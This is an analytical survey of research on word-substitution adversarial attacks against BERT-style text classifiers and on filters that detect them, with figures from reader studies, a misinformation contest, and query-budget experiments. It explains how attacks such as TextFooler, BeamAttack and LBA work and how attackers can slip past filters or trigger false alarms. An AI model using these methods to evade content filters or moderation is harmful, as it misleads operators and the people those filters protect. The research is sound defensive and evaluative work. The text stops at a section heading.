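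An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues accept an adversarial example only if every substitution in it is acceptable. Let $q$ be the share of acceptable substitutions and $p(i)$ the share of adversarial examples that contain $i$ substitutions. If substitutions are independent of each other, the share of acceptable examples is

$$P(\text{acceptable}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

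With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, an example has a 24% chance of being acceptable after one substitution, 5.8% after two, and 1.4% after three. Across the actual examples, the estimated share that is acceptable is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. The paper's headline finding that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions are not independent. They think their estimate is too high, since a reader who sees several changes at once is probably stricter than one who sees them singly. But it could also be too low, because acceptable substitutions may cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms. Suppose 44% of substitutions are acceptable in half the texts and 4% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 9.8% of examples with two substitutions would be acceptable, rather than the 5.8%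 that independence would give.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the source of the bad substitutions. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the text uses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which belongs to another sense. Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in news articles. Only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense and about 4% were other forms of the same word.

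The other sources of substitutes contained even fewer synonyms. Of the 30 nearest words in the representation that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word.

The constraints that should remove such words also performed badly. Replacing words with antonyms lowered a passage's automatic similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words left the score above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee tested the grammar checker LanguageTool by putting an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form in 1,039 news texts where it had found no errors. It then detected only 0.97 errors per text. LanguageTool also found no added grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's output,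 but this test makes that result hard to trust. Strict similarity thresholds make the problem worse because they favour other forms of the same word, which are often ungrammatical in context.

Chiang and Lee used WordNet as their standard for synonyms and did not ask readers about the words it doesn't list. Some of those words could still be suitable replacements in a particular sentence, so Chiang and Lee's figures are better evidence of why attacks go wrong than of how many altered texts a reader would reject.

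### Do odd words explain the success rates?

If attacks succeed mainly by using unusual words, training BERT on such words should make it harder to fool. Hauser and colleagues had reason to expect this, because the words that TextFooler removed from news articles had appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, compared with 18 for the words it inserted.

Their defence has two steps. The first, data augmentation, adds a copy of each training batch with up to 40% of the words replaced. It picks the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces each with a random word of at least 0.5 similarity, favouring the less similar ones. The second, post-processing, makes eight versions of each text to be classified, with 40% of the words randomly replaced. It then adds up the classifier's scores for all eight and outputs the label with the highest total.

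| Training and classification | Clean accuracy, news (%) | TextFooler's success, news (%) | Clean accuracy, Yelp (%) | TextFooler's success, Yelp (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.57 | 84.99 | 97.31 | 90.47 |
| With data augmentation | 94.82 | 52.37 | 97.10 | 29.79 |
| With data augmentation and post-processing | 93.84 | 3.93 | 96.59 | 4.37 |

The second row is good evidence that unfamiliar words explain part of TextFooler's success. The third row is weaker evidence because Hauser and colleagues ran the attack against the classifier without post-processing, then applied post-processing to the finished texts. An attacker who could query the whole system might find texts that survive this step. They acknowledge this, but expect such an attack to be difficult because the random replacements make the search less reliable.

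They also found that TextFooler applies its limit on passage similarity by comparing each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. When they made it compare with the original, the success rate against the undefended classifier fell to 24.95% on news and 49.22% on Yelp. Raising the similarity thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for passages lowered these rates to 7.51% and 11.09%.

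The title *BERT is Robust!* claims more than these results support. They show that BERT resists most close substitutions that TextFooler's search can find, but not what would happen if the attacker could rephrase whole sentences. Even in the strictest setting, attacks on an undefended classifier succeeded for about one text in ten.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked whether people could write better adversarial examples than programs. They gave 43 paid participants long film reviews and a RoBERTa classifier (a close relative of BERT) with 93.8% clean accuracy. Participants could replace single words but not add or delete any. They saw the classifier's new confidence after each change, and a display showed which words most affected its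 prediction.

When the participants could make any substitution, they fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews. When they had to preserve meaning and grammar, the rate fell to 48.8%. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews, and only 58% of those that had fooled the classifier still had the right sentiment. TextFooler fooled the same classifier on 99.4% of the reviews and kept the right sentiment in 93% of those. The participants were therefore worse than TextFooler at preserving the label, even though they had been told to preserve it.

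The human writers' examples were also mostly no more natural than the programs'. On a five-point scale, successful examples lost an average of 0.50 points of naturalness when people wrote them and 0.67 when TextFooler did, a difference that was not statistically significant. People needed far fewer queries, about 11 per successful review compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO, the slowest attack in the comparison. The human count leaves out the queries needed to display important words, so it overstates the human advantage.

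The 93% figure is far higher than the estimate by Hauser and colleagues that about 4% of TextFooler's examples are acceptable, mainly because the two studies counted different things, though they also used different texts. Mozes and colleagues asked readers for the sentiment of a whole review, whereas Hauser and colleagues required every substitution to preserve meaning. One review in the first study called a film one of "the dullest movies" the reviewer had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the phrase, but readers still gave the review the most negative rating because the rest of it was plainly negative.

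When a text repeats its message many times, validity (keeping the same correct label) is therefore easier to achieve than preserving meaning. A long review can keep its label despite several bad substitutions, but a one-sentence factual claim often can't, because one wrong word may decide whether it is true.

### Nine attacks in front of 378 readers

The largest of these reader studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They used nine word-substitution attacks to fool DistilBERT classifiers of film and business reviews, and collected answers from 378 adults. About half came from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and the rest from university networks and LinkedIn. No text was longer than 50 words.

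In the first part, each participant saw five altered and five original texts in random order, never both versions of the same text. They labelled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.

| Texts | Given the correct label (%) | Suspected (%) | Clarity of meaning (1–4) |
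| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 88.78 | 21.43 | 3.44 |
| All altered texts | 71.86 | 60.33 | 2.60 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 2.64 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.40 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 2.88 |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2 | 46.5 | 3.06 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.70 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.71 |
| SememePSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 2.34 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.26 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.72 |

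Readers disagreed with the official label for 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks can account for at most 17 points of the disagreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the originals for four attacks, including TextFooler. The suspicion figures are close to those of Morris and colleagues, whose workers suspected 57.0% of TextFooler's film reviews and 18.6% of the originals.

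BAE and CLARE were among the three least suspected attacks, but readers gave their output the right label only slightly more often than chance. Both use a language model to find words that fit the sentence, and such words can still turn a positive review into a negative one. A low suspicion score is therefore of little use without a check on validity, because an attack can look stealthy when it has produced an ordinary review with the opposite opinion.

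When readers suspected a text, they correctly picked out 45.28% of the altered words. In a separate set of altered texts, where the researchers told them how many words to look for, they found 52.38%. Native speakers were no better than others at noticing altered texts. They suspected 57.0% of them, compared with 64.6% for people with professional proficiency and 54.8% for those with limited proficiency.

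The study's design probably made readers more suspicious than those an attacker would face in practice. They knew that computers had altered some of the texts, and they were looking for them. Someone reading reviews before choosing a restaurant has no such warning. The readers also suspected a fifth of the untouched texts, which suggests how much the task itself put them on guard.

The other is the choice of texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to spread them evenly across levels of editing, up to 40% of words changed, and found that heavier editing made texts more suspicious. More than three quarters of the ratings of TextFooler's output were for texts with over 20% of their words changed. In its developers' tests on such reviews, TextFooler changed only about 14% to 17% of the words, so its typical output may be less conspicuous than the table implies. Lighter editing also partly explains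 FGA's low suspicion score, since FGA never changes more than 20% of the words.

### Does bad grammar give an attack away?

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors do not make readers suspicious. They say that, surprisingly, people reported more errors in texts they took to be human-written, but the paper's own figures seem to show the opposite.

The questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that the grammar is good. In the table behind Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion, readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in the "yes" column, 73.0% in the "no" column and 63.6% in the "not sure" column. If these columns are the answers to that question, readers were much more suspicious of texts they thought had bad grammar. The researchers appear to have read "yes" as "yes, there are errors".

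Such a mix-up would explain other odd results in the study. Readers apparently reported fewer errors in heavily edited texts, whereas LanguageTool found more. They also seemed to find the most errors in CLARE's output and the fewest in BERT-Attack's. A later part of the questionnaire showed the original alongside the altered text and asked whether the change had introduced errors, so "yes" did mean errors. The order there was reversed, with BERT-Attack worst at 55.4% and CLARE best at 16.4%. The two parts used different texts, so this is not proof, but reversed answers are a simpler explanation than readers judging less grammatical texts to be more correct.

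Under the corrected reading, readers suspected altered texts more often when the grammar was worse, just as they did when the meaning was less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". An attack designer who dropped the grammar constraint because of the published conclusion would probably make the attack easier to notice.

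### How many attacks pass both tests?

An attack meant to reach an attentive reader has to keep its label and avoid suspicion at the same time. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the two results separately. If they were independent, the share of altered texts that pass both tests would be

$$0.7186 \times (1 - 0.6033) \approx 0.29$$

The same calculation for the originals gives $0.8878 \times (1 - 0.2143) \approx 0.70$, so 70% of unaltered texts would pass both tests, compared with 29% of the "successful" attacks. Even a perfect attack could not be expected to do better than unaltered text, so the average attack reaches about two fifths of what is possible. FGA does best, with 45% passing both tests, and SememePSO does worst, with 20%.

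The assumption that the two tests are independent is probably wrong. Garbled texts are both hard to label and easy to suspect, which would make the share of texts passing both tests higher than independence predicts. But fluent substitutions that reverse the meaning avoid suspicion and fail on validity, which would make it lower. From the published totals alone, we can conclude only that between 12% and 40% of the altered texts pass both tests, compared with between 67% and 79% of the originals. These ranges don't overlap, so the altered texts do worse than the originals however the two tests are related.

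This calculation matters only for attacks that must get past an attentive reader, which some real attackers don't need to do.

### A contest scored by a formula

A more recent contest shows how far an automatic score can depart from readers' judgement. It used BODEGA, the misinformation benchmark from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. Instead of setting a minimum similarity, BODEGA scores each altered text $x^*$ by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

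$$\text{score}(x, x^*) = C \times M \times L, \qquad L = 1 - \frac{d(x, x^*)}{\max(|x|, |x^*|)}$$

$C$ is 1 if the attack changes the classifier's label and 0 if it doesn't. $M$ is an estimate, computed by a program called BLEURT, of how similar the two texts are in meaning. $L$ measures how many characters stayed the same, where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other and $|x|$ is the length of the text. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores lower the more it changes the original's meaning or characters.

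*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's entry in the contest, held at the 2024 CheckThat! lab. BeamAttack hides an important word and uses a language model to find words that fit the gap. It can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. At each step it keeps the 10 to 60 most promising versions of the text, whereas TextFooler builds up only one. Once several versions fool the classifier, BeamAttack submits the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original.

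BeamAttack changed the label of nearly every text in most tasks. Against a RoBERTa fact-checking classifier that had already had adversarial training, it scored 1.00 for success, 0.84 for similarity in meaning and 0.97 for similarity in characters. Its overall score of 0.82 was the best of the four attacks that Fazla and colleagues compared on that task.

The contest organisers then had people read a sample of the entries. The readers judged that 7% of BeamAttack's texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These were the lowest ratings of any team in that round. All the texts in BeamAttack's sample came from the fact-checking task, and 96% targeted the same RoBERTa classifier, so the low ratings apply to the setting where the automatic score was 0.82.

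BeamAttack produced one of the nonsensical results by replacing "together" with "pants" in the sentence "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together". Fazla and colleagues attribute most of the changes in meaning to the language model, which suggests words that fit the gap regardless of the word they replace. They attribute much of the nonsense to deletions. The attack also inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times across all its tasks, presumably because those words push classifiers towards one label or the other.

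The way the score is calculated probably hid some of the damage. In the fact-checking task, each text contains a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, about 257 characters in total. Changing "together" to "pants" takes seven single-character edits, which gives an $L$ of 0.97 for a text of that length. BODEGA also scores meaning separately for the claim and the evidence, then averages the two scores. If the evidence is untouched and scores 1, a claim with a poor score of 0.68 still gives an average of 0.84. BeamAttack's average scores were also 0.97 and 0.84, although its real edits will have varied.

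The readers judged whether the meaning had changed, but they did not judge whether the correct label had. Many altered film reviews can still be valid attacks, because a review can change in meaning and keep its correct label, but this is probably true of few altered factual claims.

### Rewrites by language models

All these attacks replace or delete individual words. A language model can rewrite an entire passage, which should make it easier to preserve the meaning. A 2026 experiment supports this, though it leaves open whether the rewrites look natural.

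Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to tell true personal stories from invented ones. The classifier was right 78% of the time. They then asked people and Llama 3.3, an open language model, to rewrite stories so that the classifier would give the opposite label. Both were told to keep the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. They had up to ten attempts at each story and saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt.

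A separate group of 349 people rated whether each rewrite and original followed realistically from a short summary of its story. Llama's rewrites were rated as highly as the originals. The human rewrites were rated lower, which fits the earlier finding by Mozes and colleagues that people often change more than they mean to when they concentrate on fooling a classifier. Because of the low ratings, Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites before comparing success rates. Llama was worse than people at following the length limit, and the researchers removed 52 of its 330 sets of attempts because at least one rewrite in each was too short.

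| Aim of the rewrite | Llama 3.3's success rate (%) | People's success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make an invented story pass as true | 90.6 | 52.7 |
| Make a true story pass as invented | 4.2 | 52.2 |

The result for invented stories weakens the argument that encoders are robust when an attack has to preserve meaning. That argument is based on single-word substitutions, and rewriting gives the attacker many more options. The original label is also more likely to stay correct here than in a film review, because rewording an invented story doesn't make it true. But the classifier was already fairly weak, and some of the attack's success came from rewriting alone. When Llama paraphrased an invented story with no instruction to deceive, the classifier changed its label 35.4% of the time. With that instruction, Llama's first attempt succeeded 53.8% of the time.

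The raters judged only whether a text matched its three-sentence summary, which a rewrite could do even if it changed some details. Nobody asked them whether a computer had altered the text. Llama's rewrites raised the reading level of the stories by about seven to nine school grades on average, compared with two to four for the human rewrites. One Llama rewrite turned a casual account of breakfast with a niece into a polished paragraph about "savoring the treat" and creating "lasting memories". It has none of the misplaced words that reveal TextFooler's changes, but a reader looking for computer-written text might still suspect it.

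## Tests of automated filters: how conspicuous attacks flatter a defence

On a large service, no person checks most messages for tampering, but the operator can run every message through an automated filter before the classifier labels it. Some filters block suspicious texts or send them to a moderator. Others try to undo the alteration and pass the repaired text to the classifier. Both kinds rely on traces that the attack leaves in the text, so a filter's measured quality depends on which attacks its developers tested it with.

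### One proofreader, two verdicts

The simplest filter is a spelling corrector, which replaces each word missing from its dictionary with a similar word that is in it. It is suited to countering attacks such as DeepWordBug, which changes characters in the words that most influence the classifier. DeepWordBug might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler might turn the same phrase into "faintly executed comedy", which the corrector would leave unchanged because every word is in its dictionary.

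Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, ran successful examples from both attacks through the proofreading tool LanguageTool. It filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. The filter would therefore look like a near-complete solution to a developer who tested it only with DeepWordBug, and not worth keeping to one who tested it only with TextFooler.

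The researchers ran this check to show that DeepWordBug's output is unrealistic, and they don't report how often LanguageTool changed unaltered texts. Anyone running a real filter would need to know this, because ordinary posts often contain names, slang and deliberate misspellings that LanguageTool might also change.

### Rare words and awkward sentences

Word-substitution attacks leave other traces. One is rarity: as Hauser and colleagues found, TextFooler tends to replace common words with uncommon ones. A filter called FGWS, introduced in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), reverses this. It replaces the infrequent words in a text $x$ with more frequent synonyms to get a new text $x'$, then compares the classifier's confidence in the label $c$ that it first gave. It flags the text if

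$$f_c(x) - f_c(x') > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. In one film review altered by PWWS, the attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 99.9% confidence. FGWS detected attacks better than DISP, an earlier method based on a language model, and in most comparisons it clearly beat a version of itself that ignored word frequency.

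Fluency scoring looks for sentences that a language model finds improbable. The usual score is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $p$ is the probability that the language model assigns to each word given the words before it. An out-of-place word has a low probability and raises the score. But the score is an average, so a few odd words matter less in a long text.

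Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, compared both methods with a newer filter of their own. RTD-Guard uses the part of a language model called ELECTRA that learned to spot words another model had substituted into a text. It hides the five most suspicious tokens and runs the classifier again. If the confidence in the first label shifts by more than about 0.3, it flags the text.

The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on BERT that each filter caught. Zhu and colleagues set every filter to flag 10% of unaltered texts, so a filter that flagged texts at random would catch about 10% of the attacks.

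| Dataset and filter | PWWS (%) | TextFooler (%) | BAE (%) | TFAdjusted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics, fluency score | 66.2 | 69.5 | 23.0 | 31.4 |
| News topics, FGWS | 91.0 | 82.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| News topics, RTD-Guard | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Yelp, fluency score | 37.6 | 39.8 | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| Yelp, FGWS | 88.9 | 84.7 | 62.4 | 79.7 |
| Yelp, RTD-Guard | 97.6 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

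BAE and TFAdjusted were designed with more attention to natural wording than the other attacks here. The fluency score catches far fewer of their examples, and on Yelp it is barely better than chance against TFAdjusted. It also does worse on Yelp than on the much shorter news texts, as expected from the averaging. FGWS's performance drops less, but testing it against PWWS alone would still have overstated how well it works.

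RTD-Guard's results don't fit this pattern, so more natural wording doesn't automatically defeat a filter. For BAE, this may be partly because the attack replaces words with suggestions from a language model, which is almost exactly how ELECTRA's developers made its training examples. TFAdjusted takes its words from a list of near-synonyms, so the second step may matter more there. Attacks often push a text only just past the boundary between two labels, and that step can push it back by hiding a few words.

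All four attacks swap single words. Zhu and colleagues left out attacks that rewrite sentences, arguing that they rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly. Pfründer and colleagues' experiment with rewritten stories makes this reason look weaker. A full rewrite contains no isolated substitute for RTD-Guard to find.

### Words that matter too much, and swaps that repeat

TextShield (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures each word's saliency, which is how strongly the classifier's output would respond to a small change in the numbers representing that word. Attacks target influential words, so saliency patterns in altered texts tend to differ from those in ordinary ones. TextShield calculates saliency in four ways, feeds each result to a small neural network trained to recognise attacks, and combines the four outputs. If it flags a text as adversarial, it replaces the most salient words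 with their most frequent synonyms and classifies the result.

Shen and colleagues tested it against PWWS, TextFooler and two genetic algorithms, each time training the detector without the attack they then used. On long film reviews, it caught between 90.8% and 98.0% of the altered texts. With the correction step, BERT's accuracy on TextFooler's output rose from 28.0% to 86.5%, while its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 92.3% to 88.3%.

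TextFooler was the strongest of the four attacks in most of Shen and colleagues' tests, but it was the easiest to detect on all three datasets. The attack that most often breaks an undefended classifier is therefore not necessarily the hardest test of a filter. Shen and colleagues also seem to have prepared the altered texts against the undefended BERT. The protected classifier scored 90.5% on texts altered by one genetic algorithm, which is higher than its accuracy on clean text. This could not happen if the attack had been run against the protected classifier on the same texts.

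Some traces of an attack show up only across many messages. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) reports that PWWS makes the same swaps over and over. On average, each replacement in one set of altered texts also appeared in 1,544 of the texts used to train the detectors. A detector can learn those swaps without learning anything general about tampering. When the researchers stopped PWWS from reusing any replacement, the accuracy of a large RoBERTa detector on film reviews fell from 95.0% to 50.0%, the same as guessing. A BERT detector fell from 92.7% to 50.9%.

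The second test also had far less training data, about 1,700 texts instead of 26,500, so the repeated swaps may not explain the whole fall. But SEPP, the researchers' own method, also had less training data and fell only from 96.3% to 89.6%. It compares the attacked classifier's prediction with those of other classifiers, which the altered text often fails to fool. An attack would have to fool several classifiers at once to remove this different kind of trace.

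### Breaking up or rewriting the text

Sample Shielding classifies random samples of a text, without trying to decide whether the text is adversarial. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, draw 100 samples from each text, each containing 30% of the text's words, and take a majority vote over their classifications. They tested the method against TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and TextBugger, which changes characters as well as words. On long film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 91.3% to 1%. The vote raised it to 74.4%, but lowered accuracy on unattacked reviews to 86.8%.

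The defence assumes that attacks change so few words that many samples will miss them all, but here almost every sample contains some. A sample misses all $m$ altered words with a probability of about $0.7^m$, which is 70% for one word but 3% for ten, and the attacks changed about 21 words per review (10% of an average of 215). The altered words also make up about the same proportion of a sample as of the full text. The defence probably works because the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, and removing most of the words disrupts a combination that was only just enough to flip it.

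Sample Shielding has a drawback on short texts that the original tests did not reveal. Gupta and colleagues tried it on SST-2, where the average text has about nine words and a sample has about three. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 76.8%, and TextFooler still succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% without the defence.

Gupta and colleagues' alternative is to learn the repair. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and saved each intermediate version as well as the final one. They then trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to recover the original from any of these versions and to leave unaltered texts alone. The resulting program, ATINTER, rewrites every message before classification. Its results with BERT on SST-2 depended on how closely the test attack resembled the training attack:

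| Attack | Success rate without ATINTER (%) | Success rate with ATINTER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 95.2 | 76.0 |
| PWWS | 86.6 | 77.1 |
| TextBugger | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4 | 74.7 |
| BAE | 66.1 | 65.8 |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but ATINTER barely worked against BAE. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because BAE and TextFooler get their substitute words from different sources. On news topics, ATINTER did much better, cutting TextFooler's success rate from 81.8% to 27.0%.

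### Counting the attacks that get through

A detection rate says nothing about how often the attack worked in the first place. An attack can slip past a filter easily and still do little damage if it rarely fools the classifier. A better measure multiplies the two. If $s$ is the attack success rate against the classifier and $d$ is the share of those successes that the filter catches, then

$$\text{end-to-end success rate} = s \times (1 - d)$$

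A rough example comes from the detection rates of Zhu and colleagues on news topics and the success rates that Gupta and colleagues measured for the same attacks. Both teams attacked BERT, though not necessarily the same trained copy.

| Attack | No filter (%) | Fluency score (%) | FGWS (%) | RTD-Guard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 81.8 | 24.9 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| PWWS | 56.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
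| BAE | 15.2 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

BAE is the hardest of the three attacks for the fluency score to detect, yet TextFooler still gets twice as many texts through. TextFooler also gets more through than TFAdjusted on Yelp, where Morris and colleagues reported success rates of 93.2% and 5.3% before filtering. With the fluency filter in place, about 56% of TextFooler's attempts and 5% of TFAdjusted's would succeed. Conspicuous attacks make the filter's detection rate look better, but they can still be the greater danger. Developers need to test both kinds and report the end-to-end success rate for each.

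The formula assumes that the attacker ignores the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a text that gets past both it and the classifier, so testing against such an attacker requires an adaptive attack.

### The price of false alarms

A filter that flagged every message would reduce the end-to-end success rate of attacks to zero, so this measure needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered texts that the filter flags. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections even if the false-alarm rate is low.

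Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The filter catches 90 attacks and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900 messages. A moderator reviewing the flagged messages would find about one attack in every 57. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for false alarms not to outnumber detected attacks. At the 10% rate that Zhu and colleagues allowed, there would be 9,990 false alarms.

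This problem usually doesn't show up in tests of filters, because half of the test texts are attacks. On such a set, about 95% of the texts the same filter flags would be attacks. Shen and colleagues report detection rates and F1-scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are attacks. If their test sets were evenly split, the scores imply false-alarm rates of about 3% to 11%.

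False alarms do less harm when the filter repairs texts instead of blocking them, because an ordinary review usually keeps its label after a few words change. The harm from faulty repairs shows up as lower clean accuracy, but none of the accuracy figures include blocked messages or moderators' time.

An attacker may also try to cause false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) first tested three detectors with PWWS alone, on sets of texts that were half altered and half original. The first, FGWS, was right 82% to 92% of the time in 13 of 14 combinations of classifier and dataset. The second, WDR, deletes each word in turn and checks for unusual changes in the classifier's scores. The third, UAPAD, checks whether a small standard disturbance changes the label.

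Rusert then added words next to influential ones, choosing them to make the detector flag the text while the classifier still labelled it correctly. On long film reviews, FGWS flagged 8% to 14% of the unaltered texts, depending on the classifier, and 77% to 91% of the RedHerring versions. WDR held up better on those reviews, but it flagged 23% to 45% of unaltered short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

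It is debatable whether the RedHerring cases are false alarms, because a program did alter the texts. They are still a problem for the moderator, who sees that the classifier labelled the post correctly and may stop trusting the detector. Three annotators saw each text with the verdicts of the classifier and the detector. A majority agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, compared with 67% of PWWS texts and 87% of unaltered ones.

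Rusert's remedy takes the classifier's confidence into account, because ordinary attacks lower it and RedHerring doesn't. On news topics, this raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6% but lowered its accuracy on PWWS texts from 96.8% to 88.9%.

Unaltered benchmark texts may also be tidier than the messages a service receives. Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that earlier tests of detectors for AI-written text altered only the machine-written half of the data, although people routinely run their own writing through grammar correctors or change its formatting. When Shill altered both halves, the detectors' apparent gains under attack disappeared, and some misclassified up to 100% of the altered human texts. A filter for adversarial examples does a different task but could have the same fault, so its developers should check how often it flags innocent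 messages that have been through a proofreader or a translation program.

### What the operator can see

The operator may also notice the queries used to build an attack. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, TextFooler needed an average of 95 queries for a short film review and 334 for a news text when BERT had no defence. ATINTER raised these figures to 137 and 520. Rusert and Srinivasan assume that a website would block so many queries, so their attacker works on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the finished text.

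How well their defence works depends on this assumption. If an attacker who knows about Sample Shielding runs TextFooler against a private copy that includes it, the resulting texts reduce the copy's accuracy on long film reviews to 18%. The website's accuracy on the same texts is 80% when it draws fresh random samples from them. The 18% figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve with unlimited queries to the website itself, while the 80% figure applies if the operator would notice those queries. Rusert and Srinivasan did not test whether an operator would notice them.

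A query budget, the maximum number of queries per text, makes this kind of stealth measurable. The success rate becomes a function $s(B)$ of the budget $B$, and the end-to-end rate becomes $s(B) \times (1-d)$. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, measured $s(B)$ for several attacks on BERT. The results for short film reviews show how much it matters:

| Queries allowed | TextFooler's success rate (%) | Words changed by TextFooler (%) | LBA's success rate (%) | Words changed by LBA (%) |
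| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 90.7 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 51.9 | 13.9 | 93.6 | 12.4 |
| 150 | 73.2 | 14.9 | 94.6 | 12.1 |

With the smallest budget, TextFooler uses about 20 of its 50 queries just to rank the words of a typical review.

LBA succeeds far more often with 50 queries although it sees only the final label. It starts by replacing words with random synonyms until the label flips, which is quick but can wreck the text. The rest of the budget goes on repairing the damage. At each step, LBA picks one of the changed positions and proposes another synonym, turning the current text $x$ into $x'$. It then calculates an acceptance score:

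$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, g(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\pi$ is higher for texts that read well and resemble the original, and for positions where earlier changes flipped the label. The function $g$ adjusts for how close each version is to the original in meaning. LBA accepts the proposal if $\alpha$ exceeds a random number, and only then sends a query. It checks grammar, fluency and similarity on the attacker's own computer, so the operator doesn't see those checks.

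The other final-label attacks in the comparison start in the same way and have the same success rates, but they differ in how well they repair the text. With 50 queries, the next best attack changed 21.6% of the words in short film reviews, compared with LBA's 14.0%. On long film reviews with 400 queries, the figures were 14.1% and 4.2%.

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the output at the smallest budgets. It gave LBA's short film reviews their original label 66.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the unaltered reviews. The best rival scored 66.1%, so LBA's advantage in validity on these reviews was negligible. GPT-4o rated 38.0% of LBA's short film reviews, 15.5% of its news texts and 68.0% of its long film reviews as fully understandable. These were the best scores of any final-label attack, but much of the output was still not fully understandable. Without the same score for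 the originals, it's hard to say how much of this was due to the attack.

A language model is also a doubtful judge of this question, because such attacks can fool it too. In the same study, the final-label attacks fooled GPT-4o on 71.7% of short film reviews with 50 queries. When the model labels an altered review differently from the original, the review's meaning may have changed or the model may have made a mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore also asked ten volunteers to label 50 texts per attack and dataset, made with the middle budget. The volunteers gave 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its long ones the original label, close to GPT-4o's 66.2% and 91.9%. This supports using the model as a quick first check, at least for film reviews.

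Even LBA's smallest budgets may be too large to escape notice. They let an attacker try 50 versions of a 20-word review, or 400 versions of a long one. Guo and colleagues based these budgets on TextFooler's average use, not on what an operator would tolerate.

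## Re-tests and proofs: when a defence only disrupts the attack's search

TextFooler and similar attacks search for adversarial examples by following small drops in the classifier's confidence. If a defence hides those drops, the attack fails more often and accuracy under attack rises, although the adversarial examples still exist. The score then overstates the classifier's robustness, even if every altered text reads well and keeps its correct label.

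### Rescaled confidence, identical labels

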